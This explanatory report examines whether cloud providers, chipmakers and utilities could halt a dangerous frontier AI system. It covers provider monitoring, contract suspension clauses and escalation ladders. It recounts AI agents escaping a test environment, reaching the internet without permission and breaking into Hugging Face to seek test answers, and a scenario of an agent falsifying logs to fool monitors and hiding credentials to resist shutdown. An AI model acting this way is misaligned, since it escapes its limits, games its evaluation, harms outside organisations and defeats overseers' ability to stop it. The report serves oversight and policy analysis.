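# Can cloud providers, chipmakers and utilities shut down frontier AI?

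## Who controls the equipment that frontier AI runs on

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. The companies that train them, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training takes a lot of computing and produces a huge set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

People who worry about losing control of an AI system have often focused on the hardware, because chips, buildings and power lines are harder to copy than a model's weights, which are ordinary files. In a 2024 paper covered in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, academic and industry researchers, some of them at OpenAI, argued for this approach on the grounds that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from a very concentrated supply chain.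 A small number of companies own most of this hardware, and they may be able to halt a dangerous system's training or operation without waiting for a government order. A halt could cover one customer, one model or a whole site.

No single switch would shut down frontier AI. A company can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Several companies are usually involved with those machines.

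### From a user's question to the power line

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question travels over the internet to the developer's software, which checks the user's account and passes the question to one of many running copies of the model. The developer controls this software layer almost completely. It can close the account, restrict what the model does or withdraw the model from its own service.

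The copy usually runs on someone else's machines. Compute providers rent out computing capacity. The largest, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Smaller providers such as CoreWeave specialize in AI. The provider controls the customer's access to the machines and the network around them.

The cloud provider may own the data center that houses the machines or lease it from a separate operator. In a colocation data center, one operator supplies space, cooling and power for several tenants' equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI computing, outside investors or data center builders share ownership of some sites, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers. The company that bills a customer may therefore not be the one that controls access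 to the building.

The servers do their calculations on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Whoever owns an accelerator controls it from day to day. The designer has less control after a sale, and how much depends on what it built into the chip and the software.

Electricity is the last layer. Utilities generate or buy power, transmit it and distribute it to customers, as *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes, while grid operators keep the wider system in balance. OpenAI's computing drew on about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares to the power use of roughly 1.5 million American homes. Data centers also have their own batteries and generators, so utilities do not have sole control of the power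 supply.

Businesses can also use some of the same models through a cloud company's own service, such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, in which case the cloud company runs the copies. OpenAI has no operational control over that computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that counting Microsoft's share would add around 25% to OpenAI's total. A developer would presumably need the cloud company's help to withdraw a model everywhere.

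### Training a model and running one

To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights after each batch. Thousands of chips have to work in step and constantly exchange results, so developers gather them at a few very large sites. Running a model, or inference, doesn't change its weights. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights and compute an answer, and the copies don't need to communicate with each other.

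For anyone trying to stop a system, this means that the sites that could run it are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026).

One copy of a model can run on a modest group of chips, but a popular service needs many copies. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company split its computing roughly equally between serving them and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development computing went to experiments, and less went to final training runs. Halting a training run means stopping work at a few large sites that the provider knows well, while withdrawing a model from public service means stopping many copies and cutting off the people who use them. A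 stolen or runaway copy could be running almost anywhere.

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a fleet's peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips start running three months after they are sold. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of that total. Much of the rest serves other AI companies, openly published models and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

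### How concentrated the market is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of a $168 billion market, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. SpaceX, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%, entered the top ten for the first time. The combined share of the top three barely changed over the year, though Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three.

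Those figures cover every kind of cloud customer, including companies that only store a database. Chip ownership is a better guide to who could halt frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of all the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about a quarter. The estimates miss some chips, including any smuggled into China, so the five companies' true share may be somewhat lower.

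Nvidia is the leading chip designer, with about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Google is the main exception. TPUs supply around three-quarters of its own computing, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. TPUs are now spreading beyond Google. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You calculates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that these had twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. In late October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs, according to Parekh's *AI: Google’s TPU Moment* (2026).

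This makes Nvidia less of a chokepoint than it was, but it does not spread control very widely, because the company gaining on Nvidia already runs one of the three largest clouds and trains frontier models itself. No electric utility has a national position like Nvidia's, but usually only one utility serves a given data center.

### Developers that rent and developers that own

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) belong to companies that own data centers. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

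| Developer | Whose machines it mainly used | Computing power, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's, with some rented since late 2025 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
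| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

When a developer rents its computing equipment, the provider can cut it off. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held around 500,000 H100 equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025. That one site held about two-fifths of Anthropic's computing capacity, though both Anthropic and OpenAI have since added providers.

If the dangerous system belongs to Google, Meta or SpaceX, most of the work runs on the company's own equipment, so no outside cloud provider could cut it off. The company's management would have to recognize the danger, accept the loss and halt its own laboratory. Outsiders would have leverage mainly over the chips, the electricity and any building or capacity that the parent company leases. Shutting down a whole site would also disrupt other users. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud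 business, and DeepMind probably uses less than half of the total.

The two groups increasingly overlap. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Like SpaceX, Google both rents computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it. Such a provider could have a commercial reason, unrelated to safety, to cut off a customer, but also a very large commercial reason to keep serving it.

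### Whether a company can, may and would

A cloud provider, chipmaker or utility can halt an AI system only if it meets three separate conditions. It must be technically able to do so, which includes knowing which machines to stop. It must have the right to do so under its contracts and the law. And it must be willing to act on incomplete evidence, even though the shutdown is certain to cause losses.

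SpaceX, as the owner of Colossus 1, can presumably switch the site off. Its right to do so on a given day depends on its agreement with Anthropic, and its willingness depends partly on how it weighs the danger against losing $15 billion a year. A small colocation operator might be just as able to switch off its site but have no idea what its tenant's machines are doing. A developer can be unable to shut down even its own model if it has licensed the weights to a customer who runs them elsewhere.

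### The Brown escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in order, ending with the most costly and least precise. They consider only the United States and the facilities that run models in active use. In their table, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as logging in to accounts and running programs.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
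|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the business deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or canceling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
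| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is enough to fail, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computing outside US jurisdiction |

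Detection already looks unreliable. After OpenAI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Axios, OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In tests described in Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the miss rate may not apply to ordinary misbehavior, but that caveat offers little reassurance about an agent that is trying to avoid notice.

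Canceling credentials has a similar weakness. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about, and a tool like this presumably cannot block credentials that nobody has recorded.

The paper's main illustration shows several ways of stopping an agent failing together. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased machines in a colocation data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It defeats the firm's monitoring by feeding it false logs, and it creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so nobody has a full list to cancel. The original developer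 cannot shut the agent down either, because the license gave it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The only party left to intervene is the data center operator, which has not been involved until this point.

The first three rungs fail mostly for lack of technical ability. At the facility, the main doubt is about willingness. For the compelled network cutoff, the doubt is as much about legal authority as about reaching every network path. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that officials could not lawfully cut a system's power fast enough today. Chip designers do not appear on the ladder. Cloud providers appear only on rung 2, as volunteers, but a provider that owns its buildings is also the operator on rung 4 and could act there without a court order.

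Colgan and colleagues argue against treating these failures as independent and multiplying their probabilities into something tiny. A capable system could, as part of one plan, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring and compromise the computers that would carry out the order. That seems right for a system that is trying to stay on. If a system is merely malfunctioning, the failures should be much closer to independent, which would make the series of shutdown measures more reliable.

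Even with the authority and willingness to act, people are unlikely to stop a system by cutting its power if it can re-establish itself on new machines faster than they can find it and order a shutdown. The other rungs of the ladder fail for the same reason. Colgan and colleagues assume an agent that cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere, but they acknowledge that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. An agent's own program can be small enough to run on an ordinary computer while it sends requests to a model elsewhere, and the company running that model can still refuse them. If the model's weights have been copied beyond the company's control, refusing requests no longer works, but the copy still needs accelerators wherever it runs.

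## Finding out which customer and which machines to stop

Halting a runaway copy of a model requires finding the accelerators it is running on. The compute provider is the obvious company to ask, because it assigned those machines to a customer and bills that customer for them. Providers know a good deal about who uses their machines and how heavily, but much less about what the machines are running.

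### What a provider sees by default

Cloud providers collect data on their customers for billing, marketing, running the service efficiently and complying with the law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that billing records and basic data on hardware use would probably be enough to tell whether a customer was training a frontier model, and how much computing it had used. Training is presumably easier to spot than running a model, because the provider's own network carries the constant traffic between the chips. The data center's operator can also measure how much power the servers draw.

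| What an investigator would ask | What the provider can answer without opening the customer's files |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Whatever name, contact details and payment method the customer gave, plus the network addresses that connect to the account |
| How many chips is it using, and for how long? | Close to exact figures, because the bill depends on them |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Probably, from the pattern of chip use, network traffic and power draw |
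| Which model is it? | Generally unknown |
| What data or tests is it using? | Unknown |
| What is the program trying to do? | Unknown |

A provider could therefore notice an unusually large training run without being able to tell whether the resulting model would be dangerous. Dangerous uses of existing models are even harder to identify. A few dozen accelerators running a customer service chatbot look much like a few dozen running an agent that hacks hospitals, at least until someone reports the agent's traffic. Customers can also disguise their work, and Heim and colleagues listed resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

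The three largest cloud providers also limit their own access to customer data. Lu (2025) compares their terms in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent, and to disclose it only to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no backdoors and gives governments no encryption keys. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, though they also commit it to security measures that include encryption. Lu found no public evidence that the leading providers examine the models their customers train.

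The promise not to look at customers' data covers model weights too. To check whether a customer was running a stolen copy of a model, a provider would have to break that promise or find an exception. Exceptions exist. For example, Amazon's acceptable use policy bans illegal activity and serious harm, and lets Amazon investigate suspected violations. A suspension clause may also let a provider cut off a customer without reading any of their data.

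### How confidential computing narrows the view

Encryption ordinarily protects data while it is stored or sent over a network. A program usually has to decrypt the data to work on it, and someone who controls the machine could then read it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud provider cannot read.

All three hyperscalers offer protection that keeps their own staff from seeing customer data, and Google advertises it specifically for AI work. In Amazon's version, as Lu describes it, staff can do maintenance only through a short list of commands that cannot access customer data, and no Amazon operator can get around this restriction. If a customer has turned on such protection, the provider cannot simply look at that customer's data in an emergency, even with a court order. It might first have to build decryption software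 or a backdoor, which would undo the protection it sold.

The provider still knows who is renting the machines and how many there are, and it can presumably still switch them off. But it can no longer tell on its own which ones to stop. If one of a customer's thousand servers is running a rogue agent and the rest are handling hospital records, the provider would have to stop all thousand unless it had evidence from elsewhere to pick the right one.

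Heim and colleagues also thought that, with more research, the same hardware could let a customer prove something about its work, such as having run a particular safety test, without showing the provider any sensitive data. This would be useful for developers who want to show that they are following the rules. Someone running a stolen model would have no reason to offer such a proof, so a missing proof would be informative only if every large customer had to provide one.

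### The 2024 plan to make providers check

Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and act against money laundering. Airlines have to check who their passengers are and refuse to board some of them. Heim and colleagues proposed similar duties for compute providers, in four roles:

- as securers, they would protect the AI systems they host from theft and attack;
- as record keepers, they would log how much computing each customer uses;
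- as verifiers, they would confirm customers' identities and certain facts about very large jobs;
- as enforcers, they would restrict or refuse service to customers who broke the rules.

One of their examples of enforcement was disabling an AI system that behaved like a computer worm.

The duties would apply only to computing on the scale of frontier AI, which would exempt most cloud customers. They would also cover companies that use their own data centers, so Google or Meta could not avoid them by calling the work internal. But those companies would be checking themselves unless a regulator checked them too.

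When the paper came out in March 2024, the US government was already moving in this direction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models. The Department of Commerce (2024) then proposed a rule that would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, compared this to "know your customer" checks in other industries and included foreign resellers of US cloud services. According to Lu, providers would also have had to report the names, addresses, sources of payment and network addresses of foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record keeping to American customers working on frontier AI.

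Some of the companies that commented on the proposal objected to the cost. Others warned that honest AI developers would switch to providers outside the United States, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Heim and colleagues had also written that their scheme depended on other countries adopting it. Akin Gump still expected a final rule.

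No final rule seems to have followed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but that did not necessarily end the identity checks, because they also rested on an order from Trump's first term. As of March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, listed the rule as proposed and not enacted.

A much narrower requirement took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips,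 counted across any sites that operate as one. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license.

Cloud companies therefore have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns a customer and to add up how much computing that customer's home country receives from them. This is part of the record keeping that Heim and colleagues wanted, but its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. A Chinese-owned firm training a harmless model can trigger the rule, while an American firm whose agent has escaped its controls does not.

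### When a provider searches on the government's behalf

A law could order providers to look for dangerous models themselves. In the United States, that would raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment does not cover a private company that searches for its own reasons, and officials can generally rely on what the company has already found. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent, and its searches would then have to meet constitutional standards.

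Federal appeals courts use several tests for this, and Lu draws mostly on cases about child sexual abuse material. In one, Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform was enough to keep it from counting as a government agent. In another, Google had chosen on its own to scan files, and the court noted that the law required it to report any such material it found but not to search for it.

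Lu thinks the rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have passed legal scrutiny, because it covered only training runs that the provider already knew about. A duty to inspect customers' training data would be much harder to defend. The big cloud providers don't appear to inspect this data now and have designed their systems to prevent it, so they would struggle to argue that they had started for their own reasons. They could point to their acceptable use policies, which already ban some malicious uses, but Lu doubts that this would justify detailed monitoring that began only after a new law.

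Some appeals courts have held that officials need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee had looked at, while others have allowed officials to open such files without one. A provider monitoring thousands of AI workloads would have to flag most cases automatically, so its staff might need to review each case before handing it over.

Customers have a weaker privacy claim over usage figures, such as how much computing power they used or how long a training run lasted, than over encrypted content. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. Much of this is untested. Courts have not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy in data they store in the cloud, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone cannot create such an expectation.

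The Fourth Amendment is therefore mainly an obstacle to permanent monitoring run by the government. A cloud company that investigates a customer to protect its own network doesn't face this obstacle, though it still has to consider its privacy promises. Its legal position weakens as officials direct the search more closely, but they may be the ones who know what to look for.

### The Hugging Face incident

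The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to trace a dangerous system, even one that belongs to a well-known developer. OpenAI was testing how well two models, one an unreleased research prototype, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face looking for the test's answers. OpenAI published the dates in a technical report that August.

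| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the cybersecurity test; the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software repository, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
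| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again by a new route |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing where it came from |
| July 19–20 | A new alert prompts an investigation at OpenAI, which links its agents to the breach and stops the test |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports the research model's family shut down |
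| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The intruders were AI agents from a leading developer's internal test, but Hugging Face did not know this, so it could remove them from its own systems but not stop them at the source. It suggested that they ran on either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an openly published model without restrictions.

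OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it to its own agents. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity internally, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that the company apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outsider until Hugging Face came forward. Both accounts can be true, because the July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and the two companies established the link only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two security teams compared findings.

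OpenAI was in the best position to stop the agents and had several chances to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, staff knew which test was responsible and decided to let it continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It had the technical ability and the right to stop its own test, so the failure in June was one of judgment.

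Outside companies had much less information. The agents launched part of their attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a compute provider, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Modal could presumably have shut the application down, but the customer had built it to run code that strangers submitted, so the agents' commands may not have looked unusual. In a note on the incident, Modal said that nobody had breached its platform and that no other customers' workloads were affected. It did not say whether it had noticed the activity at the time.

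Even a perfect customer-identification rule would not have helped Modal much, because Modal's records would have identified the application's owner rather than OpenAI. The agents also stored files in an account on another service, using a password or key that the account's owner had accidentally exposed. Any cloud company hosting OpenAI's tests would have seen one job among many on the account of a very large, legitimate customer. The proposed 2024 rule covered foreign customers, so it would not have applied to OpenAI.

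Even after OpenAI knew which model was mainly responsible, it took nine more days to find the last running version in that model's family. An outside provider would presumably have taken longer, or had to shut down far more of OpenAI's work to be sure of stopping the right part.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its tests and cut back their access to the internet. Its AI monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, now covers training and testing as well as coding by staff. Serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on deciding who has the authority to pause work or isolate systems.

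As of August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or test. A cloud provider would need the same information from OpenAI to stop one test without shutting down everything else on the account.

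## Cutting off a customer under contract

Once a cloud provider has traced a dangerous system to a customer's account, it can usually cut that customer off without involving a court or a regulator. The contract will almost certainly contain a suspension clause that lets the provider do this for stated reasons, often immediately. These clauses mostly deal with familiar problems such as unpaid bills, fraud and hacked accounts, so they fit some AI emergencies much better than others.

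### What the public terms allow

AWS (2026) revised its customer agreement in June 2026. Google (2025) revised the suspension rules in its cloud terms in October 2025, and its revision log shows no further change to them through June 2026. In September, Google widened its right to suspend customers over payment, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. Google can now suspend customers who use a delayed payment method, such as a bank transfer, once it reasonably determines that there is a risk of nonpayment, without waiting for a late payment. The revision also lets Google terminate immediately for a material breach that it reasonably considers impossible to cure. Azure's rules are in a subscription agreement that Microsoft last updated in March 2019 and still posts, and in the acceptable use policy in Microsoft's terms for online services.

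| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Security risk to AWS or any third party; possible harm to other customers; possible liability for AWS or anyone else; possible fraud; material breach; nonpayment | Breach of the acceptable use policy or other restrictions; protecting Google's services or other customers; suspected intrusion; compliance with the law; late payment or, for some payment methods, a risk of nonpayment | Breach of the acceptable use policy or other terms; preventing unauthorized access to customer data; nonpayment |
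| Notice | Suspension can start as soon as AWS gives notice | 24 hours to correct a policy violation; none on most other grounds | Advance notice, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately |
| Scope | Any or all services | Any or all services | The minimum necessary part |
| Duration | No stated limit; AWS may terminate if the problem is beyond remedy or remains after 30 days | Until the customer corrects the violation or the problem is over | While the need lasts; Microsoft may terminate after 60 days if the problem remains |
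| Customer's remedy | Damages up to 12 months' fees, excluding lost profits; no service credits for the suspension | Damages up to 12 months' fees, excluding lost profits; an explanation on request | Direct damages up to 12 months' payments, excluding lost profits and business interruption |

The clauses also differ in how sure the provider has to be. AWS only has to "reasonably determine" that a risk exists, so a reasonable mistake would presumably not breach the contract. Google can act on a reasonable belief when it is protecting its own services or other customers, but when it acts on a breach of its restrictions, the customer must actually be in breach. Microsoft also needs an actual violation of its policy. If Google or Microsoft cut off a customer on those grounds and the customer had not broken the rules, the company might itself have breached the contract, even if its decision seemed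 sensible at the time.

### An agent that is breaking into other companies' systems

If a customer's AI agent were using rented machines to break into hospitals' networks, AWS could suspend the whole account as soon as it gave notice. AWS's suspension clause fits this case almost exactly, because the agent would pose a security risk to third parties. The customer could not easily defend itself by showing that the agent had ignored instructions, because AWS's agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorized or not.

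Microsoft's policy fits just as well, since it bans any attempt to gain unauthorized access to a service, device, account or network, whoever owns it. But Microsoft may cut off only the minimum necessary part of the customer's service. If confidential computing hides which of the customer's servers is running the agent, Microsoft would have to argue that it needs to cut off all of them.

Google's terms are less straightforward. The acceptable use policy that Google (2026) issued in February, since replaced, banned unauthorized access only to Google's own services and equipment. A break-in at a hospital therefore breached the policy only if it counted as illegal activity or violated someone's legal rights. That is easy to show when a person directs the attack. When an AI agent has acted outside its instructions, it may be unclear whether anyone has committed a crime, since hacking laws usually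 depend on intent, but the break-in would still violate the hospital's rights.

Google's ordinary procedure would also give the customer 24 hours to correct the violation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems over July 11–13, so a day's delay could have covered much of that attack. Google probably would not have to wait, because a separate clause lets it immediately suspend a customer who breaks any of several restrictions, including the ban on violating the acceptable use policy. That clause applies "notwithstanding" the ordinary procedure, and an undated Google help page warns customers that Google may suspend them without notice if a violation creates a security emergency. A customer could still object that this reading makes the 24-hour period pointless.

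### A dangerous model that has harmed nobody

Suppose tests suggest that a customer's newly trained model could help someone make a biological weapon, or would try to copy itself given the chance, but it has done neither so far.

AWS again has the broadest grounds, because it can act if a customer's use of its services "could" expose AWS or any third party to liability. A model that is very good at hacking might also count as a security risk before any attack. The customer would reply that the clause concerns how it uses AWS, and that training and testing a model in isolation puts nobody at risk. No court seems to have considered the question.

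Google may act to protect its own services and customers, but not the general public. It would have a better argument under its ban on high-risk activities, which it defines as those where the use or failure of its services would reasonably be expected to lead to death, injury or damage. Weaponry is one of its examples. Google would have to show that harm was expected, not just possible. Microsoft is in the weakest position because its rule on high-risk uses covers harm from Azure failing, such as when medical equipment stops working during an outage. A customer running a dangerous model would not obviously break that rule if Azure was working normally.

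The providers have stricter rules for their own AI services. Microsoft can limit a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer has violated its code of conduct for AI. AWS's August 2025 service terms required customers of its AI services to follow a responsible AI policy (AWS 2025). These rules apply to a business that uses a model through Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, but they do not appear to cover a developer that trains its own model on rented chips.

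A worried provider could start by requesting information. The same AWS terms required customers to provide information about their content that AWS reasonably requested to check their compliance. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible policy violation. A customer that refused to share its safety tests might breach its contract by refusing, although it could argue that no rule required the model to be safe.

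If no other ground for termination applies, AWS and Google can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Microsoft's subscription agreement gives it no such general right over ordinary paid subscriptions. After the notice period, AWS would let a customer that had paid its bills retrieve its data for another 30 days. The developer could use that time to move the dangerous model's weights to another provider.

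### What large developers negotiate

The largest AI developers probably do not rent their computing on these terms. Google's public terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate agreement, and AWS's service terms also allow for one. A developer spending billions of dollars could ask for longer notice, narrower grounds for suspension, a higher cap on damages or no 30-day exit. In return, the provider could ask for the right to see the developer's safety tests, or to withdraw its machines if a model proved dangerous. These contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which of these terms they contain.

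More is known about SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, because SpaceX had to describe it to investors before its stock market listing. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the filing, which says that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, later called the deal a 180-day lease, with the 90-day right to cancel applying after that, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The filing does not mention a six-month lease, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. The 180 days Musk described would have run out around November 2026, so SpaceX could now leave on 90 days' notice under either version.

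In May 2026 Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity" (Willison). The press release did not include this condition, and it was unclear whether the contract did (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). A social media post does not ordinarily add a term to a signed contract. Unless the contract has a similar term, SpaceX would have to give notice or find another ground for withdrawing the machines, and it might be in breach if it switched them off overnight.

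As Musk worded it, the condition would apply only after Anthropic's AI had done something harmful, not when a model only looked dangerous. The wording also doesn't specify who decides what harms humanity, though Willison presumes that Musk would. Publishing the contract could settle whether the condition exists. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement.

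### What each step of a cutoff leaves running

A provider can cut off a customer all at once. When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the running workloads, and users lose access. A hasty cutoff can destroy evidence, so a more careful one is done in stages.

The provider would usually start by revoking the account's credentials, the passwords and keys that let people and programs control its cloud services. The customer, or an agent acting in its name, can then no longer rent more machines or change the security settings. Machines that are already on keep working, because their programs don't need the account's credentials to keep running. Some temporary credentials also stay valid until they expire, often hours later, unless the provider blocks them separately. The agent can also keep using any passwords it has stolen from other companies.

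Next, the provider blocks network traffic to and from the machines. This protects the agent's victims and cuts the agent off from any model it depends on that is hosted elsewhere. Some firewalls apply new rules only to new connections, so the provider may also have to break existing ones. The chips keep running, and a training run could continue normally if the provider cut the outside connection but left the network between the chips intact. The block also doesn't affect copies that the agent has already placed with other providers.

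Stopping the machines ends the computation, but many customers use software that automatically replaces failed machines. The provider has to disable that software first, or new copies may appear. Stopping a machine does not normally delete its permanent storage, so the model's weights and the agent's program can remain there, and anyone who regains access can restart them.

Preserving evidence should begin before the machines stop, though most lists put it last. Shutting down a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the agent's current instructions, the passwords it has stolen and the addresses it was contacting. Investigators therefore prefer to isolate the machine from the network, then copy its memory and disks before shutting it down. If the customer uses confidential computing, the provider would get only an encrypted copy of the memory.

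The contracts do little to protect this evidence. AWS promises to keep a departing customer's data for 30 days, unless AWS terminates for cause. Microsoft may delete the data without any retention period if it terminates after an unresolved suspension. Either company could keep the data longer, and would have good reason to if it expected a lawsuit.

### Parler, January 2021

The best-known cutoff of a cloud customer is AWS's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Over several weeks, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it considered incitements to violence. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, AWS decided that Parler could not control the problem. On January 9, it told Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day, and promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it elsewhere.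 The site went offline early on January 11.

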